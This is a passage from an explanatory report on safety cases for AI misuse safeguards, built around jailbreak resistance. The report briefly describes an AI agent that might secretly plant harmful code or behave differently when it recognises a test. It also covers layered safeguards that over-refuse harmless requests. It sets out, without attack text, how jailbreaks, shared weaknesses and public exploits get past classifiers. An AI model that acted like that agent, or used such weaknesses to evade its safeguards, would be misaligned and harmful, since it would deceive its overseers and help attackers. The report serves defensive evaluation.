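| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | No test result carries over | Low for novice misuse, but higher as models become more capable |
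| Bans cost attackers as much time as estimated | The risk estimate is too low, though perhaps only slightly | Moderate, because testers can't try illegal methods |
| The uplift model errs on the side of caution | The developer gets the wrong risk from the right jailbreak cost | High, because its inputs are so uncertain |
| The developer acts within a month | Attackers have time to use a jailbreak that everyone knows about | Moderate for slow harms, high for fast ones |
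| Nobody steals the weights | The thief has the model without its external safeguards for good | Low against novices, higher against governments |
| No access route lacks the safeguards | Attackers go around the safeguards | High when contractors or special customers have access |

These grades are rough, and there is a case for not grading the assumptions at all. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) argues that engineers should ask only whether an assumption could fail, because their estimates of likelihood have a poor record. Boeing expected a certain battery problem on its 787 airliner once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000 hours. By Leveson's standard, every assumption in the table could fail and deserves monitoring.

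The developer measures jailbreak resistance directly, but its evidence for most of the other assumptions is expert opinion or its own promises. Once the safeguards are fairly strong, improving the classifiers further may therefore reduce the risk less than re-examining the pathway or the contractors.

### When one weakness defeats every layer

Developers usually rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards together so that one failure does not by itself lead to harm. This protects much less if one weakness lets the same harmful requests past every layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten layers that each fail a tenth of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion times, but if they are perfectly correlated, this happens one time in ten, which is no better than a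 single layer.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the safety systems of the Large Hadron Collider, treats a shared weakness (a "common cause") as a separate term in the calculation. With three equally good layers, the chance that a harmful request gets through is

P = c + (1 − c)q³

where c is the chance that a shared weakness defeats every layer, and q is the chance that a given layer misses the request when there is no such weakness. Let c be just 1%. For each layer to miss 10% overall, q has to be about 9.1%, and P comes to 1.07%. That is nearly eleven times the 0.1% that the developer would have calculated by assuming independence. Improving the individual layers hardly helps, because halving q only brings P down to 1.01%.

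Engineers have made this mistake with physical safeguards. The blowout preventer on the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico was a stack of valves and rams meant to seal the well if oil and gas surged up it. It had redundant units, but Leveson explains that a single cause could make them fail together. In April 2010 the preventer failed to seal the well, and the blowout killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig. People across the industry had believed that blowout preventers never failed, although ineffective ones had already contributed to several serious accidents.

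Leveson's other example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had assumed that the O-rings sealing its booster rockets would fail independently. Tests disproved this many years before the fatal launch, but nobody recorded the change in the database at the centre where managers made the launch decision.

Different teams can produce the same weaknesses. Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight tested whether programs written independently to the same specification would fail independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It also describes a recent repeat of the experiment in which five AI coding agents, running on 23 models, produced 48 versions of the original program, and researchers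 again found substantial shared failure. A safety classifier built from the same kind of model as the one it protects could likewise fail on the same inputs as that model.

In the example safety case, several safeguards depend on the classifiers. The developer suspends and bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and it learns about jailbreaks partly from its output classifier. If an attacker disguises requests in a way the classifiers don't recognise, the classifiers will neither block the requests nor flag them as suspicious. The developer then has no grounds for a ban, and its daily retraining misses the jailbreak unless somebody reports it. Blocking, banning and retraining are therefore closer to one layer of defence than three. The jailbreak bounty is more independent because it relies on people outside the company.

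Two 2026 studies measured how much such layers overlap. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks that stop AI agents from taking dangerous actions, such as deleting a company's database. Some checks were language models acting as judges, and one was a list of rules that looked for patterns in the text.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
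|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule list and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge stopped only about half of what the first one missed. The rule list was slightly worse than a judge on its own, but it was a much better addition to the first judge because it made different mistakes. Yang also found that adding rules for cloud services cut the list's own misses by a fifth but stopped none of the dangerous actions that the rest of the system had let through, so a developer who judged the new rules by their individual score would have overrated them. However, Yang did not test an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

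*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around small open models and included adaptive attackers. The layers were not independent, and one classifier provided nearly all the protection. Much of this dependence arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. Predictions based on each safeguard's separate results were therefore too optimistic. Without the strongest classifier, the remaining layers together let through more harmful requests than predicted, and the full set refused 83% of a sample of harmless requests, not the predicted 60%. The models were small and older, so these numbers may not carry over to a commercial system.

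A developer can avoid multiplying uncertain percentages for each layer by red-teaming the whole system at once. Clymer and colleagues largely do this, since their red team attacks the refusal training and the classifiers together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing layers separately to locate faults and together to see how they interact.

Independence between safeguards still matters even when the whole system has tested well, because it affects how suddenly the safeguards can fail. If the layers have different weaknesses, an attacker who gets past one must still beat the others, which gives the developer time to notice. But discovering a weakness that all the layers share can immediately cut the time a jailbreak takes from months to minutes.

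### Does it help to guard one model when others are weak?

A novice who can't get an answer from a well-guarded model can try another one. In May 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct harmful request. But Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area they tested, which included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Their three methods took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort. The quickest was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which still worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek can improve its next release, but it can't repair copies already downloaded.

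Some models that run only on their developers' servers are vulnerable to jailbreaks too. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It reports a cost of $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest leading models an attacker can access.

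Strong safeguards on a single model may achieve little when weakly guarded alternatives exist. A safety case like that of Clymer and colleagues counts only the risk that releasing a model adds compared with withholding it, and other developers' models are available either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year attempt some attack, and that one succeeds without AI, five with a weakly guarded open model, and eight with a stronger model whose safeguards have failed. Before the open model existed, a failure of the stronger model's safeguards would have added seven successful attacks, but now it adds three. The open model has made the developer's safety case easier to make, even though it has also made the world more dangerous.

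This reasoning is correct but incomplete. Two developers with weak safeguards could each point to the other's model and correctly claim that their own release adds almost no risk, even though together they have given attackers help that neither had to provide.

The case for safeguarding a stronger model depends on how far it outperforms the open alternatives. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, it scored an estimated 32%, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test of advanced science questions, the scores were much closer, at 90% and 96%. An attacker who wants help with hacking therefore gets much less from the open model, so strong safeguards on the better one are well worth having.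 The advantage in scientific knowledge looks much smaller, though exam questions are a poor measure of whether a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work.

An eight-month lead is also temporary. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025 with its High-capability biology safeguards. CAISI did not test weapons knowledge, which matters most here, so the two models may differ on it. If they are similar there too, by spring 2026 anyone could download a model offering roughly the help that OpenAI's safeguards had been restricting.

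Attackers can also combine models. They might get most of their questions answered by an open model and save the guarded one for the few steps that the open model gets wrong. This undermines the uplift model's assumption that novices would ask the guarded model everything they would ask an unprotected one. It also weakens Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4, in which novices need dozens of answers. An attacker who needs only three answers from the guarded model might manage with a few narrow jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues let their red team use other AI models. A developer could go further and score the testers only on the requests that the best open model fails to answer.

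## How should the assumptions be written down?

RAND printed a sample of assumptions from the Army's plan, and the ones that were arguably load-bearing were all unstated. This can easily happen in a safety case written as ordinary prose. A writer goes from "the red team would need months" to "an attacker would need months" without noticing that the second statement assumes attackers are no better than the red team. To prevent this, safety engineers use notations that reserve a place for assumptions and for reasons to doubt them.

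### Assumptions in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims appear in rectangles as "goals". A "strategy" explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and each branch ends in a "solution", a circle that refers to evidence. Assumptions have their own symbol, an oval marked with the letter A, which the author attaches to the goal or strategy that relies on it. Part of an invented case might look like this, with an indented list in place of the diagram:

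- Goal 1: Releasing the model gives novices hardly any help with the attack.
  - Assumption A1: Nobody steals the model's weights.
  - Strategy 1: Consider each way in which a novice could get help from the model.
    - Goal 2: A novice would need at least 300 hours to find a universal jailbreak.
      - Assumption A2: Novices are no better at finding jailbreaks than the red teams.
      - Solution 1: Neither of two red teams found a universal jailbreak in 600 hours.

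The author uses an oval to mark a statement as assumed, without giving evidence for it. The assumption applies to the goal beside it and everything below that goal, so A1 applies to the whole case and A2 only to Goal 2. This makes A2 look less important than it is, because if novices turn out to be better than the red teams, Goal 2 loses its only evidence and Goal 1 fails too. To find out whether an assumption is load-bearing, a reader still has to apply the negation test and follow the consequences up the diagram.

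The oval also lets the author state a doubtful claim without supporting it. Nobody needs evidence that ordinary users have no switch for turning off the classifier, but A2 could well be false. A2 would be better redrawn as a goal with its own evidence, which is how Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues treat the red team's skill in their example safety case.

### How a defeater works

Another common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), can make this normal practice. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built on it in Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases in which every step of the argument needs a "side-claim" that explains why the step is justified. In the invented case, the step from the red teams' results to Goal 2 treats testers as stand-ins for attackers, so it needs a side-claim that attackers are no better than testers. This is the same claim as A2, but the author now has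 to support it.

Assurance 2.0 also calls for people to challenge the case. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning, and it often begins with "unless". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up".

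In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to examine an Assurance 2.0 case. In the positive view, reviewers check that each claim follows from the ones beneath it. In the negative view, they look for defeaters. In the residual-doubt view, they consider the doubts that remain after the defeaters have been answered.

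Suppose a reviewer of the invented case writes, "Unless attackers share what they find, which the red teams could not do." The developer could try to refute this, perhaps by showing that sharing had not helped attackers against earlier models. The reviewer can then raise a defeater against that new claim, for example that the earlier models may have had different classifiers. The developer could instead change the case, either by letting the red teams share methods with outsiders and testing again, or by lowering the claim from 300 hours to 100.

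The developer could also accept the defeater as residual doubt. This means recording that attackers may do better by sharing, estimating how much difference sharing could make, and explaining why the conclusion still holds. Acceptance is reasonable for a doubt that could not overturn the conclusion, but it is much harder to justify here because a single shared jailbreak could reduce 300 hours to a few minutes. A developer can also go wrong by accepting many doubts that each seem tolerable alone. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask, "Are doubts acknowledged only locally but neutralised globally?"

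### Cards and tables for defeaters

A diagram has little room for all this. People have extended GSN to hold more detail about defeaters, but Gohar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the diagrams quickly become unwieldy. After reviewing 46 papers, they listed 16 things that a record of a defeater should contain, such as its origin, its severity and the risk remaining after mitigation. They then designed a card that accompanies the safety case and organizes this information under six questions. The right-hand column below applies their card to the sharing of jailbreaks.

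| Part of the card | Fields | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag, type, version, date, status | JB-03, "sharing", evidence-based, version 1, October 2026, open |
| What? | Claim or evidence affected, description, source | Goal 2. A novice could copy a jailbreak from someone else. Raised by an outside reviewer |
| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity and impact | The tests measured discovery, not copying. Assumes that a copied method works for a beginner. High severity |
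| Who? | Tools used, people's expertise | Two red teamers and a biosecurity specialist, no automated tools |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase of the system's life | Someone publishes a method. Unpredictable. After release |
| Where? | Component, operational context | Both classifiers, in the public app and the API |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability, limitations, residual risk | Search public forums daily and retrain. Untested against a fast-spreading method. Private groups are out of sight |

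A free-form comments section follows, where reviewers can record disagreements. Gohar and colleagues also recommend keeping rejected arguments, because later reviewers can learn as much from them as from accepted ones.

They filled in one card for a drone's collision-avoidance system and another for a circuit made of DNA. The drone's safety case assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. While filling in the card, the team noted that this fails when the sensors are badly calibrated, because combining them then amplifies their shared errors. The card labels the affected claim C3.2, but the paper's main text labels it G1.2. Somebody updating a large safety case would have to catch many such inconsistencies.

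Barrett and colleagues used a simpler table, which lists 18 defeaters, each with a category, the part of the case it targets, a status and a severity. They spent 12 weeks on a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose chief executive wants an AI agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. They studied the danger that the agent might secretly plant harmful code, rather than jailbreaks, but the table would suit either subject.

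The case claims that four properties are jointly sufficient. One defeater is that a single weakness could defeat all four, which would make the claim false. Layers of safeguards against jailbreaks raise the same worry. The team marked this defeater as open and high in severity. Another is that the agent might recognise a test and behave differently. The team rated this as high in severity for the part of the case that argues from inability and as irrelevant to the part that relies on outside controls, so a defeater's severity depends on which argument it attacks. A third is that nobody had derived the case's target of one in 10,000.

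The team resolved only one of the 18 defeaters, and they did so by changing the argument rather than refuting the defeater. The original argument relied on the assumption that oversight designed for human staff would work equally well on an AI, which is much faster and produces far more. The team withdrew this assumption and added stricter controls. They regarded the remaining defeaters as signs of missing evidence, not proof that the case would fail. Even so, their question changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls first.

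The card and the table both record doubts well, but neither has a field for the person responsible or the date of the next review. The card has room for monitoring and mitigation, but not for an advance decision about what to do if the defeater proves correct. A developer that relies on jailbreak resistance needs to record all three missing items.

### An entry for jailbreak resistance

A complete entry in a register of assumptions might look like the following. The company and all the numbers are invented.

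| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A novice needs at least 300 hours of work to get usable answers to 40 of the 50 requests in test set B |
| Why it is load-bearing | Below 300 hours, the estimated risk is above the company's limit |
| Model version | Model 4.1 with input classifier 12 and output classifier 9 |
| Access route | The public app and the API. Access for vetted biologists and theft of the weights have separate entries |
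| Attacker | No laboratory training, up to $30,000, free use of other AI models and anything posted online |
| Evidence and date | Two outside red teams worked 600 hours each from 7 September to 2 October 2026. The better team got 22 answers |
| Open defeaters | JB-03: attackers can share methods with one another |
| What would refute the claim | Anyone gets 40 answers in under 300 hours, including by copying a published method |
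| What would make the evidence out of date | Any change to the model or either classifier |
| Owner | The head of safeguards, by name |
| Review date | 4 January 2027, or as soon as the evidence is out of date |
| Action if refuted | Send all biology requests to an older, weaker model within 24 hours. Withdraw the new model if no fix passes a retest within seven days |

Unlike the sentence "our safeguards are robust", the entry specifies what would make its claim false. If somebody posts a trick that gets three answers from the test set, the claim still stands, because three is far fewer than 40. If a tester gets 40 answers after 200 hours in November, the claim is false and the head of safeguards has a day to act. If a thief copies the weights, another entry fails and this one is unaffected. A company that had written only the vague sentence could repeat it after each of these events. Doubts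 can be equally vague. Gohar and colleagues found several published defeaters that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work."

The exact wording also prevents some arguments. When Anthropic and the hacker Pliny disagreed about whether Pliny had jailbroken Fable 5, they were arguing after the event about what counts as a jailbreak. If the definition had specified a set of requests and the number of answers required, they could have checked whether Pliny got that many. They might still have disagreed about whether 40 was the right number, but that disagreement is more useful, and a developer can have it with reviewers before release.

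The entry distinguishes a refuted claim from one whose evidence is out of date. If the company updates a classifier in November, the September tests no longer show that the model is hard to jailbreak, even though nobody has shown that it has become easier. Barrett and colleagues wrote a similar rule for RobotCorp. Their top claim covers one configuration of the agent for three months. An agent built on a new version of the underlying model would have to pass validation again before it could add code to the company's products. A rule as strict as the one in the table would be impractical for a developer that retrains its classifiers daily. Such a developer could run a short automatic test after each update and save the full red-team exercise for larger changes.

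Naming the access route matters most when other companies build products on the model. RobotCorp considered reusing a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for the same underlying model, but that case covered use inside Google, under oversight that customers don't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues therefore want AI developers to give customers a list of the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what customers must do to keep them true, as suppliers of railway and car components already do. For jailbreak resistance, such a list might require customers to leave the classifiers on and give the developer enough information to ban a persistent attacker.

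A developer can't write out all its assumptions at this length. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage takes a lot of time and money and that the right balance varies between fields. One sensible approach is to write full entries only for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and to list the rest in one line each.

### What companies have put in writing

Most AI developers' public commitments are much less specific than this. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with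 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would score 54%.

One group of criteria, risk analysis and evaluation, covers the kind of reasoning in the "why it is load-bearing" field. SaferAI wants a company to set a limit on the risk it will accept and then pair two measurable thresholds, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards must work once the model is that dangerous. For example, a company might commit to releasing a model that can guide a novice through a certain procedure only if testers need at least 300 hours to jailbreak it. Without a limit on acceptable risk, nobody can judge whether 300 hours is enough. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%, and the combined best practice reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining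 how much risk it would tolerate.

SaferAI also scores companies on what it calls assurance processes, such as safety cases, which are meant to give positive evidence of safety when security and safeguards against misuse are not enough. More generally, Stelling and colleagues criticize phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

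These scores measure what companies commit to in their frameworks, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. A framework covers all of a company's models, so some of the missing detail could appear in the documents for a particular release. Anthropic's ASL-3 report, for example, was far more specific about jailbreaks than a general claim that safeguards are robust. But unless the framework requires that detail, the company can leave it out for the next release.

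The law could discourage precision too. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company not to write down any number it could later be shown to have missed.

### The duty to state failure conditions in Europe

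*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold".

The chapter also requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaking. The report must describe the safeguards' limitations and the company's assumptions about how people will use the model. A company whose justification rests on safeguards could hardly leave a universal jailbreak that takes little effort off its list of failure conditions, since such a jailbreak is foreseeable and would defeat the argument. However, the code does not require the company to specify a number of hours,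 name an owner for each condition or decide in advance what to do if it occurs.

If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company must update its report "within a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming the update. A company's most capable models generally need a new report every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the company changes a model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

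Signing is optional. The experts who led the drafting call the code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the EU's AI Act in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. But signing has an advantage because regulators will assume that companies that follow the code comply with the act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Other companies must prove compliance another way. CSET lists the act's own safety duties for the most advanced models as testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The explicit duty to state failure conditions comes from the code.

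The public may never see these conditions. The AI Office gets the full report, but companies need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Some secrecy is justified, since the entry above would show attackers how much effort had failed and how long a fix might take. A developer could still publish the claim, the date of the tests and the version tested without revealing much sensitive information.

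### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), at the University of York, where GSN began, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. They think engineers should build a safety case throughout a system's life, from the first design to its retirement, whereas AI safety cases mostly appear when a developer has a finished model and wants to show that it is safe to release. They compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because its makers made many careful decisions while designing it, and the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

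The York researchers also find mistakes in the notation. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough. Without that argument, an assumption about the quality of the tests could easily go unnoticed. The York researchers also reject the proposal by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues that regulators review a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case, because Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases.

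AI researchers have given some attention to the rest of a system's life. Buhl and colleagues discussed it briefly, and the 2025 example of a safety case against misuse depends on red-teaming that continues after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this and credit the field with rigorous evaluation methods. But the gap they describe does exist for training. A developer might make a model safer by removing dangerous biology from its training data, since no jailbreak can restore what was removed. A safety case written just before release can only report whether the developer did this.

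OpenAI has since begun to apply the idea earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and learns from a score. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models more complex in ways that are hard to foresee.

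OpenAI's training safety guidelines fill some of the fields that defeater cards lack, although they cover models that misbehave during training rather than users who jailbreak them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says that the senior leader of a training run is responsible for its safety case, and that a member of another team writes a dissenting report to which the training team must reply. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. The company was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

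### Can good documents make people overconfident?

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review concluded that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes.

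A list of defeaters can make the problem worse if it includes what Gohar and colleagues warn are "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look thoroughly tested without threatening it. A developer could fill 30 cards with minor doubts, answer them all and never mention that the red team was inexperienced. Gohar and colleagues call this defeater hacking and admit that their own cards do not prevent it. They suggest formal criteria for when a list is complete, automatic searches of logs and past failures for missing defeaters, and assessment by outsiders. Outside assessment seems the most promising of these for jailbreaks, since an independent red team has little reason to choose easy objections.

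Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects more broadly that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it distorts how people think about the evidence. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer needs only one convincing argument, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that both complaints describe safety cases done badly. In a good one, engineers gather evidence about risks throughout development, and military equipment stays under review until it goes out of service. This is a fair account of how the method should work, but the Nimrod shows that an established industry can also get it wrong.

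Barrett and colleagues see a newer danger in documents written by AI, which can read well even if nobody at the company understands the argument. They propose that whoever approves a release should also write a personal statement of what they understand, what they are taking on trust from colleagues and what they don't understand. For each gap, the approver would say whether the decision depends on it. An executive needs to know how the risk estimate changes if a jailbreak takes 30 hours instead of 300, but may not need to know how a classifier works internally. The proposed tests of this understanding include having the approver defend the case without help from an AI and find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

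The RobotCorp team designed tests of this kind but did not try them on anyone. They found that preparing the statements forced them to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had spent weeks building the safety case.

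## How is jailbreak resistance tested, and what have tests found?

A claim like "a novice needs at least 300 hours to get 40 of these 50 requests answered" has to be supported by testing. In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published principles that set out five steps for evaluating misuse safeguards. The developer first states which attacker and which harm the safeguards must stop, and then describes the safeguards. The third and fourth steps are testing, which continues after release, and the fifth is the argument that the evidence is good enough. Clymer and colleagues built their example safety case on these steps and described the testing in enough detail for a developer to follow. The testing produces an evasion cost curve, which plots the number of harmful requests a tester gets answered against the hours spent.

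### How to draw an evasion cost curve

The developer first chooses which type of attacker to model, because this determines the testers' budget and required skill. In the example, the attacker is a novice with little money who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. A developer worried about a state weapons programme would need to give testers far more money and time, and a curve for novices would be of little use.

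Specialists in the threat then write the harmful requests. These should cover each stage of causing the harm, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards must not see the requests, or it could end up blocking those and little else. Some requests are too dangerous to show even to testers. The developer can replace them with milder ones, but it must then show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the replacements as thoroughly as the originals.

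The red team is made up of contractors, who get a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and members of the public, who earn money only for the requests they get answered. Because contractors can get bored and stop looking for new attacks, the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest.

A tester can submit text from any number of conversations as an answer. The grader scores it from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the pre-mitigation model would give, which is the same model without safeguards and answers every request. A jailbreak that produces only vague or wrong answers therefore earns a low score, although a simple count of refusals would treat it as a success.

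The developer also has to decide how to treat testers' bad answers. Penalising mistakes is realistic, because a real novice who follows bad instructions loses time. But penalties work only if testers don't already know the right answers, and testers who attack the same requests month after month will learn them. Clymer and colleagues therefore take the more cautious approach of letting testers resubmit without penalty, at most once every five minutes.

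Each tester produces one curve. Here are three invented ones for a set of 50 requests, with the number answered after a given time:

| Hours spent | Tester A | Tester B | Tester C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 150 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| 160 | 14 | 41 | 3 |
| 200 | 18 | 46 | 4 |

Tester A collects narrow jailbreaks one at a time. Tester B finds nothing for 150 hours and at that point looks like the least successful of the three testers. B then finds a universal jailbreak and uses it to get through most of the set within about a day.

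The developer next combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours anyone worked. Clymer and colleagues keep the whole spread of results at each point because an average can hide the most successful testers. In the invented example, the average after 200 hours is about 23 answers, well short of 40, yet one tester in three has passed 40. Extending the curves is harder than combining them. Nobody looking at B's first 150 hours could have predicted the next ten, so a smooth line through early results can badly overstate how long the safeguards will hold. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously so that the developer never has to extrapolate far.

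Forty answers could also all come from the easy stages of the route. To prevent this, the developer can score testers by the stage where they have the fewest answers, which pushes them to find methods that work at every stage.

### Why account bans are a separate test

Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and their results vary more. So the developer in the example adds time to testers' scores instead of banning them.

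Suppose the second red team finds that getting a new account takes five hours. If Tester A would have lost 12 accounts to bans, A's 18 answers would have taken 260 hours instead of 200. If Tester B would have lost only three, all before finding the universal jailbreak, B's 41 answers would have taken 175 hours instead of 160. Bans slow down someone who needs many attempts that the classifiers flag much more than someone with a reliable method that they don't detect.

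The daily retraining that blocks known jailbreaks can also need its own test, because when testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer has few chances to see how well the retraining works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak found and giving them to different testers, so that the developer can check the retraining more than once.

### Results in hours

Anthropic ran an early exercise of this kind before any of its releases depended on safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes a bug bounty to which the company invited 405 people. Participants attacked a prototype whose classifiers Anthropic had built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten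 answered with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six answered with a similar level of detail to that model.

The team reported over 3,000 hours of work, a figure from the cautious end of an estimate based on usage logs. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the number of hours in a claim like this can be uncertain by a factor of two. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but a fault in the surrounding software had let some text reach the user after the classifier flagged it. The classifier had worked, but an attacker could still have exploited the software fault.

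The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. But the volunteers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, so the study did not show that either of these now outdated systems was both that hard for people to break and that convenient to use.

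AISI has its own specialists try to jailbreak companies' models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. By the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

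Hundreds of people spent 3,000 hours attacking one system and failed, while one expert succeeded against another in seven. These results don't contradict each other, because the systems and rules were different. The totals also exaggerate the difference in effort per person, since 3,000 hours is about seven hours for each person invited, though those who took part must have averaged more. Many hours from a crowd are good for finding a weakness that somebody can stumble on, but they are a poor substitute for a specialist with time to build one idea on another.

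The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies with the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. In its report, AISI attributes such gaps to where developers have put their effort. Some classifiers cover only one kind of misuse, and models answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Across the models in a public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between capability, measured by scores on a hard science test, and resistance to attack. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

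Developers' own summaries can be much vaguer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 draws on AISI's tests, a bug bounty, an internal red team and other outside testers. Its executive summary concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That may well be true, but it is too imprecise to use in a risk calculation, and readers could disagree about whether a 50-hour jailbreak would refute it.

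### Results in dollars

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures jailbreak resistance as a price rather than in hours of expert work. To calculate the price, the team started with 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which software can combine into over 100 million different attacks. They ran 1,000 random combinations against each model in June and July 2026, along with 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

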